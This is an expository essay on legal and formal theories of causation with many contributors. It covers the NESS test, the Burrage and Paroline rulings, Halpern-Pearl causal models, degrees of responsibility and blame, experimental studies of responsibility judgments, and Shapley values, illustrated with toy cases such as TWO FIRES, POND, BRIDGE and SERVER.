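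The ruling is a limited guide to blame. The judges were interpreting contracts, and they said that fault was irrelevant to what an insurer had agreed to cover. They also declined to give a general rule for events with hundreds of thousands of contributors. Richard Wright, the legal scholar most closely associated with the NESS test, had argued that even a teaspoon of water added to a flood is part of its cause, because a million people might have produced the whole flood by each adding a teaspoon. Wright treats whether the person with the teaspoon should be liable as a separate moral question. The court disagreed that causation is purely a question of fact, and said that whether any one of very many events counts as a cause depends on why someone is asking.

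Two US rulings in 2014 reached different results. *Burrage* concerned Joshua Banka, who died after a binge on several drugs, including heroin that Marcus Burrage had sold him. A federal statute sets a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" the use of a drug the defendant supplied. Two experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say that Banka would have lived without it. The prosecution argued that the heroin's contribution was enough, because it was part of a mixture that, as a whole, was a but-for cause.

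All nine justices voted to reverse Burrage's conviction on that count. Scalia's opinion gave "results from" its ordinary meaning, which requires but-for causation. The prosecution had also conceded that some contributions would be too small to count, but could not say how small. A jury would have had to guess whether a drug that made death 50%, 15% or 5% more likely had contributed enough. The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether the longer sentence applies when the defendant's drug would have killed by itself. So a defendant in the position of a camper in TWO FIRES might still face that sentence, while one in the position of an agent in SERVER would not.

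Three months later the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Paroline v. United States*. Thousands of people had viewed images of a woman's abuse as a child, and knowing this continued to harm her. Doyle Paroline had possessed two of the images. A statute required offenders to pay for losses that were the "proximate result" of their offence, and she sought the full amount of her losses from him. The Court accepted that nobody could show her losses would have been any smaller without Paroline. His possession of two images could not have caused all her losses by itself, so the exception for sufficient causes didn't apply.

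The victim in *Paroline* and the government both relied on a theory that the court had just rejected in *Burrage*, which treats each act as a cause if the acts together caused the harm. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Supplemental Brief for the United States* called it accepted tort law. In *Burrage*, though, Scalia had pointed out that as late as 1984 no judicial opinion had supported the leading textbook's version of it. The majority in *Paroline* called such tests "a kind of legal fiction", reasoning that an act neither necessary nor sufficient for a result did not strictly cause it. But they thought the fiction served a sound purpose, because without it a person harmed by thousands would have no remedy, while a person harmed by one offender would.

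But the majority would not make Paroline pay for all her losses. They told the trial court to set an amount, neither severe nor token, that matched his relative role in the process behind them. Judges could consider how many offenders had contributed, how many images the defendant had, and whether he had passed them on. Chief Justice John Roberts, in dissent, thought any figure would be arbitrary. Courts that had awarded her less than her full losses had ordered between $50 and $530,000.

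The wording of the two statutes and the consequences at stake each explain part of the difference. A judge can order a small payment for a small contribution, but a 20-year minimum sentence applies in full or not at all. Roberts, Scalia and Clarence Thomas did not think that was enough of a difference, since they were in the majority in *Burrage* and dissented in *Paroline*. The British and American majorities also describe the same structure in opposite ways. The UK judges thought it incontrovertible that each person pushing the bus has a causal connection to its destruction. Only *Paroline* assigns an amount to each contributor, and it gives no formula for doing so.

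### The NESS test

When the necessity test fails, an obvious substitute is to ask whether an act was sufficient for the harm. Lando and Schweizer, in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, note that courts have sometimes done this. Schultz, in *Further Ruminations on Cause-In-Fact*, finds that Swedish lawyers do it too, and that they seldom explain when one may switch tests. The sufficiency test works for the campers in TWO FIRES and for A in BRIDGE, but not for anyone in SERVER or for B in POND.

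The NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", combines the two ideas. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed the approach in *Causation in the Law* (1959), and Wright gave the test its modern form in 1985. To apply it, we list the conditions that actually held, including the acts of the people involved and background conditions such as the dry forest or the 10-unit train. An act is a cause if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set of these conditions.

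With the background held fixed, these are the minimal sufficient sets already listed for the five cases. The but-for test requires an agent to make a marginal contribution of 1 to the full set of actors, while the NESS test requires this for at least one set. This version of the NESS test gives the same answers as searching for minimal sets whenever adding agents never reduces the harm. If agent *i* is pivotal for a large set, we can remove the other members one at a time, as long as the remaining set is still sufficient, and *i* will stay necessary until we reach a minimal set.

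| Case | But-for causes | NESS causes | Sets that show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWO FIRES | nobody | A and B | {A} for A, {B} for B |
| TWO KEYS | A and B | A and B | {A,B} |
| POND | A | A, B and C | {A,B} for A and B, {A,C} for C |
| BRIDGE | nobody | A, B and C | {A} for A, {B,C} for B and C |
| SERVER | nobody | all five agents | any three agents |

Every contributor passes the test, but it excludes others. Smith, who was speeding on a distant highway when the car went over the edge, belongs to no minimal set. Neither does an agent in SERVER that keeps to the steady pace while the other four send bursts. If a power cut brings down the service while all five agents are at the steady pace, the power cut is a cause and the agents are not. The difference reward could not make this distinction.

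At least one court has reasoned in a similar way. *A scalable approach to causal responsibility* describes a 1995 Florida case about a person who was shot twice while wearing a faulty bulletproof vest and would have died even if the vest had worked. A working vest would have saved the victim if the first bullet had not been fired, and the court accepted that as enough for factual causation. In a 2015 California workers' compensation case, neither of two drugs was a but-for cause of death, but each would have been one if the doses of the other drugs had been different. That court also found a cause, though only a marginal one.

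The NESS test depends on what "sufficient" means. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, complains that definitions in ordinary English leave readers to work this out, and causal models are meant to fix the problem. Dyrkolbotn gives an example. One dose of a poison is deadly. One dose of its antidote would presumably stop the poison, but two doses don't, and they are deadly on their own. Bill takes the poison and both doses of antidote, and his liver fails. In the table of v(S) the poison passes, because it is deadly when nobody supplies an antidote. But Wright's test uses only conditions that actually held, and Bill did take the antidote. Once we include both doses, they are sufficient without the poison, so the poison fails the test, though Dyrkolbotn thinks it contributed. The five small cases avoid this problem because adding an agent to any of them never removes the harm.

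Even where the test works, it shows only whether each agent was a cause. In BRIDGE, Ferey and Dehez find it natural to suspect that A, who could have brought the bridge down alone, had more causal power than B or C, but all three pass the test. An engineer deciding which agent to switch off first in a larger incident would get only an unranked list of agents.

### Dividing one contribution into several

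Green's asbestos example raises a harder problem. A disease requires 100 units of asbestos, and 21 defendants each supply 5. Any 20 of them supply exactly enough, so there are 21 minimal sufficient sets. Each defendant belongs to 20 of these sets, so all 21 are causes. If instead one defendant supplies 100 units and another supplies 5, the victim still breathes in 105 units, and the second defendant has done just what each defendant did in the first case. But the 100 units are enough alone, and no minimal sufficient set includes the other 5, so the second defendant is not a cause.

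Whether the small defendant counts as a cause therefore depends on how the other 100 units are divided among suppliers. If 20 of the original companies merge, the twenty-first stops being a cause of the disease, although the victim's exposure is unchanged. The same could happen in SERVER if one operator replaced several agents with a single agent that sent as many requests as they had sent together.

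To avoid this, we could divide the large contribution. If we treat the 100 units as one part of 95 and another of 5, the part of 95 and the small defendant's 5 form a set of exactly 100 in which both are necessary, so the small defendant passes again. David Fischer, another legal scholar, used a splitting argument against the NESS test in *Insufficient Causes* (2005). The test has no rule for when a contribution may be split, and whether it may be can decide the case. Fischer welcomed the test as an aid to thinking but doubted that anyone would find a mechanical test that settles the difficult cases.

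If we may always split contributions, very small ones pass the NESS test. Suppose a fourth person, D, adds a weight of 0.1 units in BRIDGE. If we count only whole weights, D belongs to no minimal set, because A is enough alone and so are B and C together. But 2.9 units of B's weight, all 3 of C's and D's 0.1 make 6, and the rest of that set is too light to collapse the bridge without D's share, so D counts as a cause. Wright's view of the teaspoon seems to need this kind of splitting, because the teaspoon isn't necessary for the flood unless we set aside some of the other water. Splitting is easier to accept for water and asbestos, which come in amounts, than for votes or turns of a key, since half of one may do nothing at all.

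In its comments on section 27, the Institute described cases in which one person's contribution is enough to cause the harm, while another's is enough only together with part of the first person's. BRIDGE would be such a case if C had left nothing, because B's 3 units would reach the limit only with 3 of A's 6. The Institute left it to the courts to decide whether the second person is a cause in such cases. That is hard to reconcile with the comment on toxic doses, which counts every exposure before the disease as a cause and makes no exception for a small dose beside a sufficient one.

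Under a separate rule for trivial contributions, section 36 of the Restatement excuses a person whose contribution to a sufficient set "pales by comparison" with the others. Such a person is still a factual cause but is not liable, which is close to Wright's position on the teaspoon. Because the rule compares each contribution with the others, it could excuse the defendant who supplied 5 units beside another's 100, but not the 21 who supplied 5 units each. That seems the better result, because all 21 would escape liability if each could compare its share with the total. The Restatement's notes call it "obviously untenable" to say that none of two dozen small contributions was a cause. A court that allows splitting can still protect a minor defendant if it can determine when a contribution is small enough to excuse.

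### Contribution to a mechanism

In *Unnecessary Causes*, Stapleton proposes an alternative that avoids the search for sets. Under her test, a factor is a cause if either the outcome would not have happened without it or it contributed positively to the mechanism that produced the outcome. Each person on the bridge added weight to the load that broke it, so A, B and C are all causes, and so is D with 0.1 units. The defendant who supplied 5 units of asbestos is a cause whether the other 100 came from one company or twenty, and the test doesn't require dividing up those 100 units.

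The task is then to identify the mechanism, which is straightforward when weights press on a bridge or chemicals mix in a pond, but harder when two processes could have led to the same result. Dyrkolbotn notes that a smoker's exposure to asbestos did not necessarily contribute to lung cancer if smoking caused the cancer by a different process. A court then needs medical evidence about how the cancer developed, because the size of each exposure will not settle the question. For SERVER, the equivalent would be a log showing whose requests were waiting when the service failed. With the directors' vote, the mechanism is a rule in the company's constitution. We can say that every vote in favour contributed to the majority, but that claim relies on the rule for counting votes as much as on any process we could observe.

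Stapleton's test also counts very small contributions as causes, and it does not quantify them. She can define causes this broadly because she leaves the question of damage to a later stage. Edelman, who counts only necessary conditions as causes, would have to deal with the merged fires outside causation. Both approaches could lead to the same judgment against the two campers, so Stapleton and Edelman disagree partly about where in the reasoning to put the exception.

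### From cause to payment

Even if a court finds that all five agents in SERVER caused the failure, the victim can recover the loss only once. When several wrongdoers cause a single harm that a court cannot divide, they may be jointly and severally liable, which means that the victim can claim the whole amount from any of them. The American scholar John Henry Wigmore defended the rule on practical grounds, arguing that it would be unfair to deny a victim compensation for being unable to prove how much of the damage each wrongdoer did, when together they certainly did all of it. He wrote of the wrongdoers, in a passage that CALI reproduces, "let them be the ones to apportion it among themselves."

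In a claim for contribution, a defendant who has paid more than its share recovers the excess from the others. Suppose the bridge's owner collects the full loss of 1 from C, who left 3 of the 12 units of weight. If the shares follow weight, C can recover 1/2 from A and 1/4 from B. If they are equal, C can recover 1/3 from each. A court might also consider fault, such as whether A had seen a sign giving the weight limit. The NESS test determines who shares the loss but not how much each should bear, and Ferey and Dehez offer the Shapley value as a benchmark for dividing it.

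The arrangement also determines who bears the risk that a defendant cannot pay. If A is bankrupt, joint and several liability leaves the loss with B and C, and the owner is still compensated. Under the alternative, several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the owner would lose A's half. Joint and several liability can therefore make a minor contributor pay for a major one, which is tolerable only if the minor contributor has a realistic chance of recovering some of the money. The majority in *Paroline* refused to make Paroline pay for everything partly because he had no clear right to contribution from the thousands of other offenders and no practical way to collect it.

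The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive uses the same two stages. If two or more businesses are liable for the same damage, the injured person can hold them jointly and severally liable, and national law governs the claims between them. The Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer that builds a small software firm's component into its own product can agree by contract not to recover from the firm if the component is defective. The Directive compensates only individuals, for injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. A company that lost business because of the failure in SERVER would have to rely on its contracts or ordinary national tort law.

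## Causal models and degrees of responsibility

A structural causal model consists of variables and of equations that make some variables depend on others. For TWO FIRES, let A = 1 if camper A lets a fire escape and A = 0 if not. Define B in the same way for the other camper, and let H = 1 if the house burns down. The equation for the house is

H = max(A, B).

For TWO KEYS, where H stands for the flood, the equation is H = min(A, B). These equations work in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program. Changing what the campers do can change what happens to the house, but a house that burns down for some other reason doesn't make anyone's campfire escape.

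The values of endogenous variables depend on the rest of the model, while exogenous variables stand for whatever the modeller takes as given, such as the dry weather or the campers' moods. Only an endogenous variable can be a cause, so oxygen can't be a cause of the fire if the modeller takes it as given. Halpern suggests that lawyers make much the same distinction between causes and mere conditions.

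To find out what would have happened if camper A had been careful, we intervene on the model by setting A to 0, leaving every other equation alone and solving for H again. Since B is still 1, the house still burns, so A's carelessness fails the but-for test. If we set both A and B to 0, the house survives. Every entry in the tables of v(S) comes from such an intervention, with everyone outside *S* set to the baseline action.

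### What "sufficient" means in a model

To show why the NESS test needs a definition of "sufficient", Halpern uses a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for Pamela's death, and the drinking alone is not, so Claire's act appears to pass the test. Wright's answer is that Pamela also had to be alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that adding this condition makes the set no more sufficient, because Pamela dies either way. If she is alive at that moment, the poison kills her, and if she isn't, she is already dead. It is also hard to know where to stop adding conditions, such as that Pamela is not immune to the poison and that nobody gave her an antidote.

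A causal model limits the conditions to its own variables. In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, Beckers (2020) calls a set of values sufficient for an outcome if the outcome's equation produces that outcome whatever values the other variables take. In TWO FIRES, A = 1 is sufficient because max(1, B) is 1 for either value of B. In our five cases, an extra contributor never prevents the harm, so we only need to check what happens when everyone else takes the baseline action. A set S is therefore sufficient exactly when v(S) = 1.

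Beckers uses this to define a direct NESS cause, which is a necessary element of a sufficient set of values that actually held. A NESS cause is anything connected to the outcome by a chain of direct NESS causes. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) had already proposed a similar definition, which Beckers rejects because it misses some but-for causes. In one example, a trainee assassin loses his nerve and his supervisor shoots the victim instead, but under Halpern's definition her shot is not a cause of the death.

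Whether something counts as a cause also depends on the values that the model's variables can take. In an example of Wright's, one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. If the first defendant could only release all 15 units or none, the second defendant's discharge is not a cause. If the first could have released any amount, the second's discharge is a cause, because its 13 units would have been decisive if the first had released only 4. Halpern thinks the model should include the amounts that the defendant could actually choose.

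A court could decide whether to split a company's contribution by asking whether the company could have supplied only part of it. When one company supplied 100 units of asbestos and another supplied 5, the second is a cause if the first could have supplied 95. People may still disagree about whether the first company could have done so, but Halpern sees it as an advantage that disputes about causes become disputes about which model fits the facts.

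### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

In 2001 Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation that keeps the but-for test but lets us apply it in a hypothetical situation. Had camper B been careful, the fate of the house would have depended on camper A, so A is a cause, and the same argument works for B. It is hard to decide which hypothetical situations to allow. Suppose one man loads a second man's gun, the second man doesn't fire, and a third kills a prisoner with his own gun. Under the 2001 definition, loading the unused gun was a cause of the prisoner's death, because the death would have depended on it if the second man had fired and the third had not.

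Halpern and Pearl tightened the definition in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) then replaced the complicated part with a simpler rule that lets us change the acts we are testing but hold other variables only at their actual values. A set of acts *X* is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

1. The acts in *X* and the outcome really happened.
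2. If we change the acts in *X*, while freezing some set *W* of other variables at their actual values, the outcome doesn't happen. *W* may be empty.
3. No smaller part of *X* meets the first two conditions.

In TWO FIRES, both fires escaped and the house burned, so the first condition holds. Changing A alone fails the second condition, because B's fire still burns the house and freezing B at 1 doesn't help. Changing B alone fails for the same reason. Changing both saves the house and changing only one doesn't, so the pair meets the second and third conditions. The cause is therefore the pair of acts, and each act is only part of a cause. In TWO KEYS, changing either act prevents the flood, so each is a cause by itself. The earlier versions count all four acts as causes, so they don't distinguish the two cases.

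A more detailed model can change the result. We could add variables for whether A's fire alone, B's fire alone, or the merged fire burned the house. The first two are actually 0. If we hold them at 0 and make A careful, the house survives, so A's act is now a cause by itself. Halpern defends this on the grounds that anyone who adds such variables cares about how the house burned, and A's fire made a difference to that.

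### When one fire arrives first

In one case of preemption, A's fire burns the house down a few minutes before B's arrives. The minimal sufficient sets are still {A} and {B}, as in TWO FIRES. If we relied on them, we would count B's fire as a cause of the house's destruction, even though the house had already burned down before B's fire arrived.

We need variables for what happened between the campfires and the house. Let R_A = 1 if A's fire reaches the house while it is still standing, and define R_B in the same way. The equations are

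R_A = A,

R_B = 1 if B = 1 and R_A = 0, and otherwise 0,

H = max(R_A, R_B).

The actual values are R_A = 1 and R_B = 0. To test A's act under the modified definition, we freeze R_B at 0 and set A to 0. Then R_A is also 0 and the house survives, so A's act is a cause. If we set B to 0 instead, R_A stays at 1 and the house burns whatever else we freeze, so B's act alone is not a cause. It is not part of a larger cause either, because A's act is enough without it.

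The frozen situation is strange, since B's fire reaches a standing house and does not damage it. We consider it only because B's fire did not actually burn the house. Halpern notes that the model must contain a variable whose value depends on which process did the harm. In a murder trial with two gunmen, that variable might be the side on which the bullet entered the body.

Beckers's version of the NESS test also gives the right answer here. A chain runs from A's act through R_A to the burning, but no such chain runs from B's act, because B's fire never reached a standing house. So the NESS idea can capture preemption in a suitable model, even though the sets in v(S) do not.

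The chains create a different problem, though. Suppose A is careful and B's fire burns the house. A's care is necessary for R_A = 0, which was needed for B's fire to find the house standing, and that led to the burning. Under the NESS test, A's care is then a cause of the fire damage. Beckers finds this kind of result unacceptable and adds a requirement that a cause make some difference. Under the resulting counterfactual NESS definition, an act is a cause if

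- a chain of direct NESS causes connects it to the outcome, and
- the agent had an alternative that would not have led to the same outcome along that chain or any part of it.

A's care led to the burning through R_A and R_B. If A had let the fire escape, the house would have burned through R_A alone, which is part of the same route, so A's care is not a cause. When A's fire does burn the house, the route is R_A. If A had been careful, the house would have burned only through R_B, which is not on that route, so A's fire is a cause even though preventing it would not have saved the house.

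In the five cases, taking the baseline action never helps to bring about the harm, so the new requirement excludes nobody and each contributor is individually a cause. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers 2023) uses the definition as one condition of responsibility. Another condition is that the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. Beckers holds that if two assassins' bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same instant, each assassin is clearly responsible, though neither could have prevented the death. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, each shot is only part of a cause, but this matters little if we also hold people responsible for parts of causes.

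### Causes as minimal repair sets

The modified definition picks out acts whose removal prevents the harm, while the NESS test picks out acts that are enough to produce it. Du and Chen proved in 2026 that the two identify the same contributors whenever additional harmful acts never reduce the harm. They also proved that the minimal causes under the modified definition are the minimal repair sets, which are sets of acts whose joint removal prevents the harm, but not if any one of them is left in place.

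The proof begins with the frozen variables. If removing harmful acts can only lower the other variables, then freezing some of those variables at their actual values can only help preserve the harm. Freezing therefore never helps an act qualify as a cause, and we can ignore it. A set of removals then prevents the harm exactly when it includes at least one act from every minimal sufficient set. In BRIDGE the minimal sufficient sets are {A} and {B,C}, so we must remove A and either B or C. The minimal repair sets are therefore {A,B} and {A,C}.

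We still have to show that the same agents appear in both lists. Suppose an agent belongs to a minimal repair set. Removing that agent's act must break some minimal sufficient set that the rest of the repair set leaves intact, since otherwise the repair set would not be minimal. The agent therefore belongs to that sufficient set and passes the NESS test.

For the other direction, take an agent in a minimal sufficient set *T*. No minimal sufficient set contains another, so every other minimal sufficient set has a member outside *T*. Removing the agent, along with one such member of each other set, prevents the harm. We may be able to restore some of the removed acts, but not the agent's, because the agent is the only member of *T* we removed. The agent therefore belongs to a minimal repair set.

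The proof covers all five cases, but not the case in which two people push a car one way and a third pushes it the other way, where adding a person can prevent the harm. Preemption has to be dealt with first. Before it looks for causes, Du and Chen's system checks whether each command's effect contributed to the outcome and discards the commands whose effect never arrived.

### Degrees of responsibility

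Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* compares a candidate who wins an election 11–0 with one who wins 6–5. Every vote for the winner is a cause of the victory in both elections, but the winner's voters in the second seem more responsible. The paper therefore defines an act's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act pivotal. An act that is not a cause has degree 0. At 6–5, every winning vote is already pivotal, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. At 11–0, five other voters would have to switch first, so *k* is 5 and the degree is 1/6.

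In the five cases, the *k* changes and the agent's act together form a minimal repair set. The agent's degree of responsibility is therefore 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal repair set that contains the act.

| Case | Minimal repair sets | Degrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWO FIRES | {A,B} | A 1/2, B 1/2 | 1 |
| TWO KEYS | {A}, {B} | A 1, B 1 | 2 |
| POND | {A}, {B,C} | A 1, B 1/2, C 1/2 | 2 |
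| BRIDGE | {A,B}, {A,C} | A 1/2, B 1/2, C 1/2 | 3/2 |
| SERVER | each of the ten sets of three | 1/3 for each agent | 5/3 |

Every contributor now has a positive degree of responsibility, which falls gradually as redundancy grows, while the difference reward drops to zero as soon as there is any redundancy. When *n* ≥ 3 agents send bursts, each has a degree of 1/(*n*−2), which is 1 for three agents, 1/2 for four and 1/3 for five. In Green's asbestos example, if 20 companies supply exactly the 100 units needed, each has a degree of 1. With 21 companies, each has a degree of 1/2, because one other company would have to be removed to make it pivotal.

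The totals vary because a degree measures how far the actual situation is from one in which this act decides the outcome, and is not a share of anything. Two acts can both decide the same outcome, as the two keys do. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman similarly argued in 1985 that several people can each be fully responsible for what they did together, where "fully" means "without reduction", not "solely". In cases like these five, the total is never less than 1, because each act in a minimal repair set of *m* acts has a degree of at least 1/*m*. A court that charged each agent their degree times the loss would collect twice the loss in TWO KEYS.

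The degree does not measure the size of a contribution. In BRIDGE, A left enough weight to bring the bridge down alone, but has the same degree as B and C. A very small contributor can also have a surprisingly high degree if the others could have left any smaller weight than they did. The fourth person, D, left 0.1 units. If A had left nothing and B had left 2.95 units, the total without D would have been 5.95, just short of the limit of 6. Two changes therefore make D pivotal, and D's degree is 1/3, compared with 1/2 for A, who left 60 times as much.

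Halpern admits that the definition is naive and suggests several alternatives. We could use 1/2^k, so that responsibility falls faster with each change, or give some variables larger weights. We could also count how many different changes make an act pivotal. Suppose one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, all cast for the winner, and each may split their votes. The smaller voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and would still be 1/2 if they had one vote and the larger voter had 1,000. But only three of the eight ways in which the larger voter could have voted differently make the smaller voter pivotal, so counting changes would give 3/8. It would also distinguish the contributors in BRIDGE. Of the three ways to remove one or both of the other weights, all make A pivotal, but only one makes B pivotal. Halpern has not explored what else would follow from this alternative.

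Degrees of responsibility also depend on which hypothetical situations the modeller accepts as reasonable. In the preemption case, A's degree is 1 if we may imagine B's fire reaching a standing house and leaving it unharmed. If we reject that as too abnormal, we must imagine that B was careful, and this extra change lowers A's degree to 1/2. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock allow only hypothetical situations at least as normal as what happened, where "normal" can reflect frequency, moral rules or conventions. Halpern concedes that this gives modellers a lot of freedom, since they could rule out almost any cause by choosing a convenient ranking of situations by normality.

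### Blame and what the agent knew

Assigning a degree of responsibility requires knowing all the facts. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its average degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to be the loaded one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

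The same calculation works for SERVER. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that none, two or four of the others will send bursts. If it sends its own, its degree of responsibility will be 0, 1 or 1/3, so its blame is (0 + 1 + 1/3)/3, or 4/9. An agent that was certain it was alone has a blame of 0. This calculation distinguishes the two agents by their beliefs, which the table of v(S) could not do.

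We can also assess blame using the beliefs that the agent should have had. If a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies, the doctor's blame is 0 given what the doctor believed. But if the danger is well documented and a careful doctor would have checked the patient's blood pressure, the blame is high given what a careful doctor would have known. An agent in SERVER that ignored a warning about other users could be judged in the same way.

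Knowledge can also reduce blame in a way that is harder to accept. The more people an agent expects to join in the harm, the less blame it has for taking part. An agent certain that exactly two others will send bursts has a blame of 1, while one certain that 99 others will has a blame of only 1/98.

### Group blameworthiness

The problem is worse under a different definition by Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner. They measure an agent's "blameworthiness" by how much more likely the agent believed its act made the outcome than an alternative would have, and reduce this if the alternative was burdensome. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, illustrate the problem with 100 fishermen on a lake where all the fish will die if at least 10 overfish. Each fisherman expects at least 10 others to overfish whatever he does, so each overfishes,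 and the fish die. Since each thought his choice would make almost no difference, each has a blameworthiness close to 0. We can't fault their beliefs either, because they turned out to be true.

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore ask what a group could have achieved by coordinating. A group's blameworthiness, compared with one possible form of coordination, is

(reduction in the probability of harm) × (N − extra cost) / N,

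where *N* is a number larger than any of the costs and determines how much cost matters. The group's overall blameworthiness is the highest value among the forms of coordination open to it. If the fishermen share no common language, coordination may be so costly that the result is close to 0. If they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing, it is high.

To divide the result among the members, Friedenberg and Halpern propose three requirements:

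- The members' shares must add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group.
- Renaming the agents must not change their shares.
- An agent that adds at least as much to the blameworthiness of every group in one scenario as in another must have at least as large a share in the first.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all three. If the agents in SERVER expected five bursts and could have arranged a steady pace at no cost, the group's blameworthiness would be 1 and each agent's share 1/5. If arranging it would have cost half of *N*, the total would be 1/2 and each share 1/10.

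The philosopher David Cooper would reject the first requirement. He compared some group failings to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination and can't be credited to the separate ingredients. On that view, a group can be to blame for something even if there is no correct way to divide the blame among its members.

In Friedenberg and Halpern's numerical example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill, but five members vote no and the bill fails. The first member believed that each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that *n* members could raise everyone's chances by 5*n* percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of 100*n*. Changing her own vote would have cost her another 2,000. Given these beliefs, the group's blameworthiness is about 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If a member had the same beliefs but could have changed her vote for only 500, her blameworthiness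 would be 0.120 and the group's would be unchanged.

A member who voted yes, with the same beliefs and costs as the first, still has a blameworthiness of 0.022 because she could have put pressure on the others. This makes sense if members had a duty to get the bill passed. But the measure includes what people could have prevented as well as what they did, as with the passer-by who had enough water to put out both campfires, so it would be less suitable for deciding which agents took part in an attack.

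### Harm that leaves the victim no worse off

On a common but-for account of harm, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. This account gives the wrong answer in the preemption case. If A had been careful, B's fire would have burned the house a few minutes later, so A's fire left the owner hardly any worse off.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), replace the but-for comparison with actual causation. An act harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than both a default level of well-being and the alternative outcome used in the causal test. In the preemption case, that test compares the burned house with a situation where A is careful and B's fire does no damage. The owner would then still have a house, so if the default is having one, A's fire harmed the owner. In TWO FIRES, the modified definition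 would attribute the harm to the two acts together.

The result depends on the default, which the definition takes as given. A parent who refuses a child an ice cream makes the child less happy, but this is harm only if having ice cream is the normal state of affairs. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), a rival analysis, objects that an act can cause a person's well-being to fall below the default without being harmful. It also criticizes the definition for comparing an act with whichever alternative makes it look most harmful, instead of with one chosen default action.

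### Whether people's judgments follow the degree

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is meant to capture an intuition, so we can test whether people share it. For *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) recruited 40 people online to judge players in an imaginary game show. Each player had to click on a moving dot a set number of times within a time limit. In some challenges every member of the team had to succeed, in others one success was enough, and others mixed the two rules. Participants first rated how critical player A was to the team's outcome in each challenge. They then saw nine sets of four results and rated how responsible A was for the team's win or loss.

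When the researchers kept the challenge the same and varied only the results, the ratings rose with the degree of responsibility. A's average rating was 48 out of 100 when two other players' results would have had to change to make A pivotal, and 58 when only one would. In two situations where A was already pivotal, the averages were 82 and 90. A but-for rule would have assigned A no responsibility in the two situations where A was not pivotal.

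The ratings departed from the degree of responsibility when the rules of the challenge changed. In two situations that each required two changes, A's average rating was 54 if the team could not have won without A's success and 31 if a teammate could have succeeded in A's place. When one change was required, the averages were 66 and 25. Participants seemed to consider how important A was before anyone played, as well as how close A came to deciding the result.

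Some judgments reversed the order that the degrees predict. If both members of a team had to succeed and both failed, either failure alone was enough for the team to lose, as in TWO FIRES, so A's degree is 1/2. If one success would have been enough and both failed, both failures were necessary for the loss, as in TWO KEYS, so A's degree is 1. Participants held A more responsible in the first situation. They did the same with teams of four, where the degrees are 1/4 and 1.

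Across all the situations, the degree of responsibility had a correlation of 0.77 with the average ratings, and the but-for rule had a correlation of 0.74. Adding a simple measure of how critical A was raised these correlations to 0.90 and 0.89, respectively. The two rules made very similar predictions for most of the situations, so the overall correlations hardly distinguish them. The better evidence for the degree of responsibility is that people still held A responsible when A's result made no difference, and held A more responsible when fewer changes would have made that result decisive.

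An earlier experiment by the same researchers tested whether people divide a fixed amount of blame among everyone who failed. In one challenge, the team needed C, D and at least one of A and B to succeed. Participants blamed A more when only C had succeeded than when only B had, although three players failed both times. C's success brought A closer to deciding the result, whereas when B succeeded, A's failure could have mattered only if B had failed too. Dividing a fixed amount of blame among the three who failed can't explain this difference.

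All these players had the same goal and knew the rules, and the experiments did not vary what they intended or could foresee. Lagnado and colleagues accept that the degree of responsibility leaves out intentions, which affect how much people blame each other in ordinary life.

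## Shapley and Banzhaf values: averaging over what the others do

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility depends only on the nearest situation in which an agent would be pivotal, so A's degree in BRIDGE is no higher than B's or C's. Two older measures depend on every situation in which an agent would be pivotal, and both give A more than the others. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published one in 1953. The other is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who used it in the 1960s to measure voting power.

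### Six orders of arrival

Suppose the firms in POND pour in their chemicals one after another. The salmon die as soon as the total reaches 75 units, and the firm that brings it to that level triggers the harm. The case doesn't specify an order, so we consider all six possible orders.

| Order | Running total | Firm that tips the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 80, 110 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 80, 110 | C |
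| B, A, C | 30, 80, 110 | A |
| B, C, A | 30, 60, 110 | A |
| C, A, B | 30, 80, 110 | A |
| C, B, A | 30, 60, 110 | A |

Firm A tips the harm in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. B and C tip it in one order each, so each has 1/6. The shares add up to 1 because exactly one firm tips the harm in each order.

In TWO FIRES the first fire to arrive always tips the harm, and in TWO KEYS the last key does. Each agent is first in half the orders and last in the other half, so each of the four agents in these two cases has a value of 1/2. In BRIDGE, A tips the harm unless it comes last, so A has 2/3 and B and C have 1/6 each. In SERVER the third agent to arrive always tips the harm, so each of the five has 1/5.

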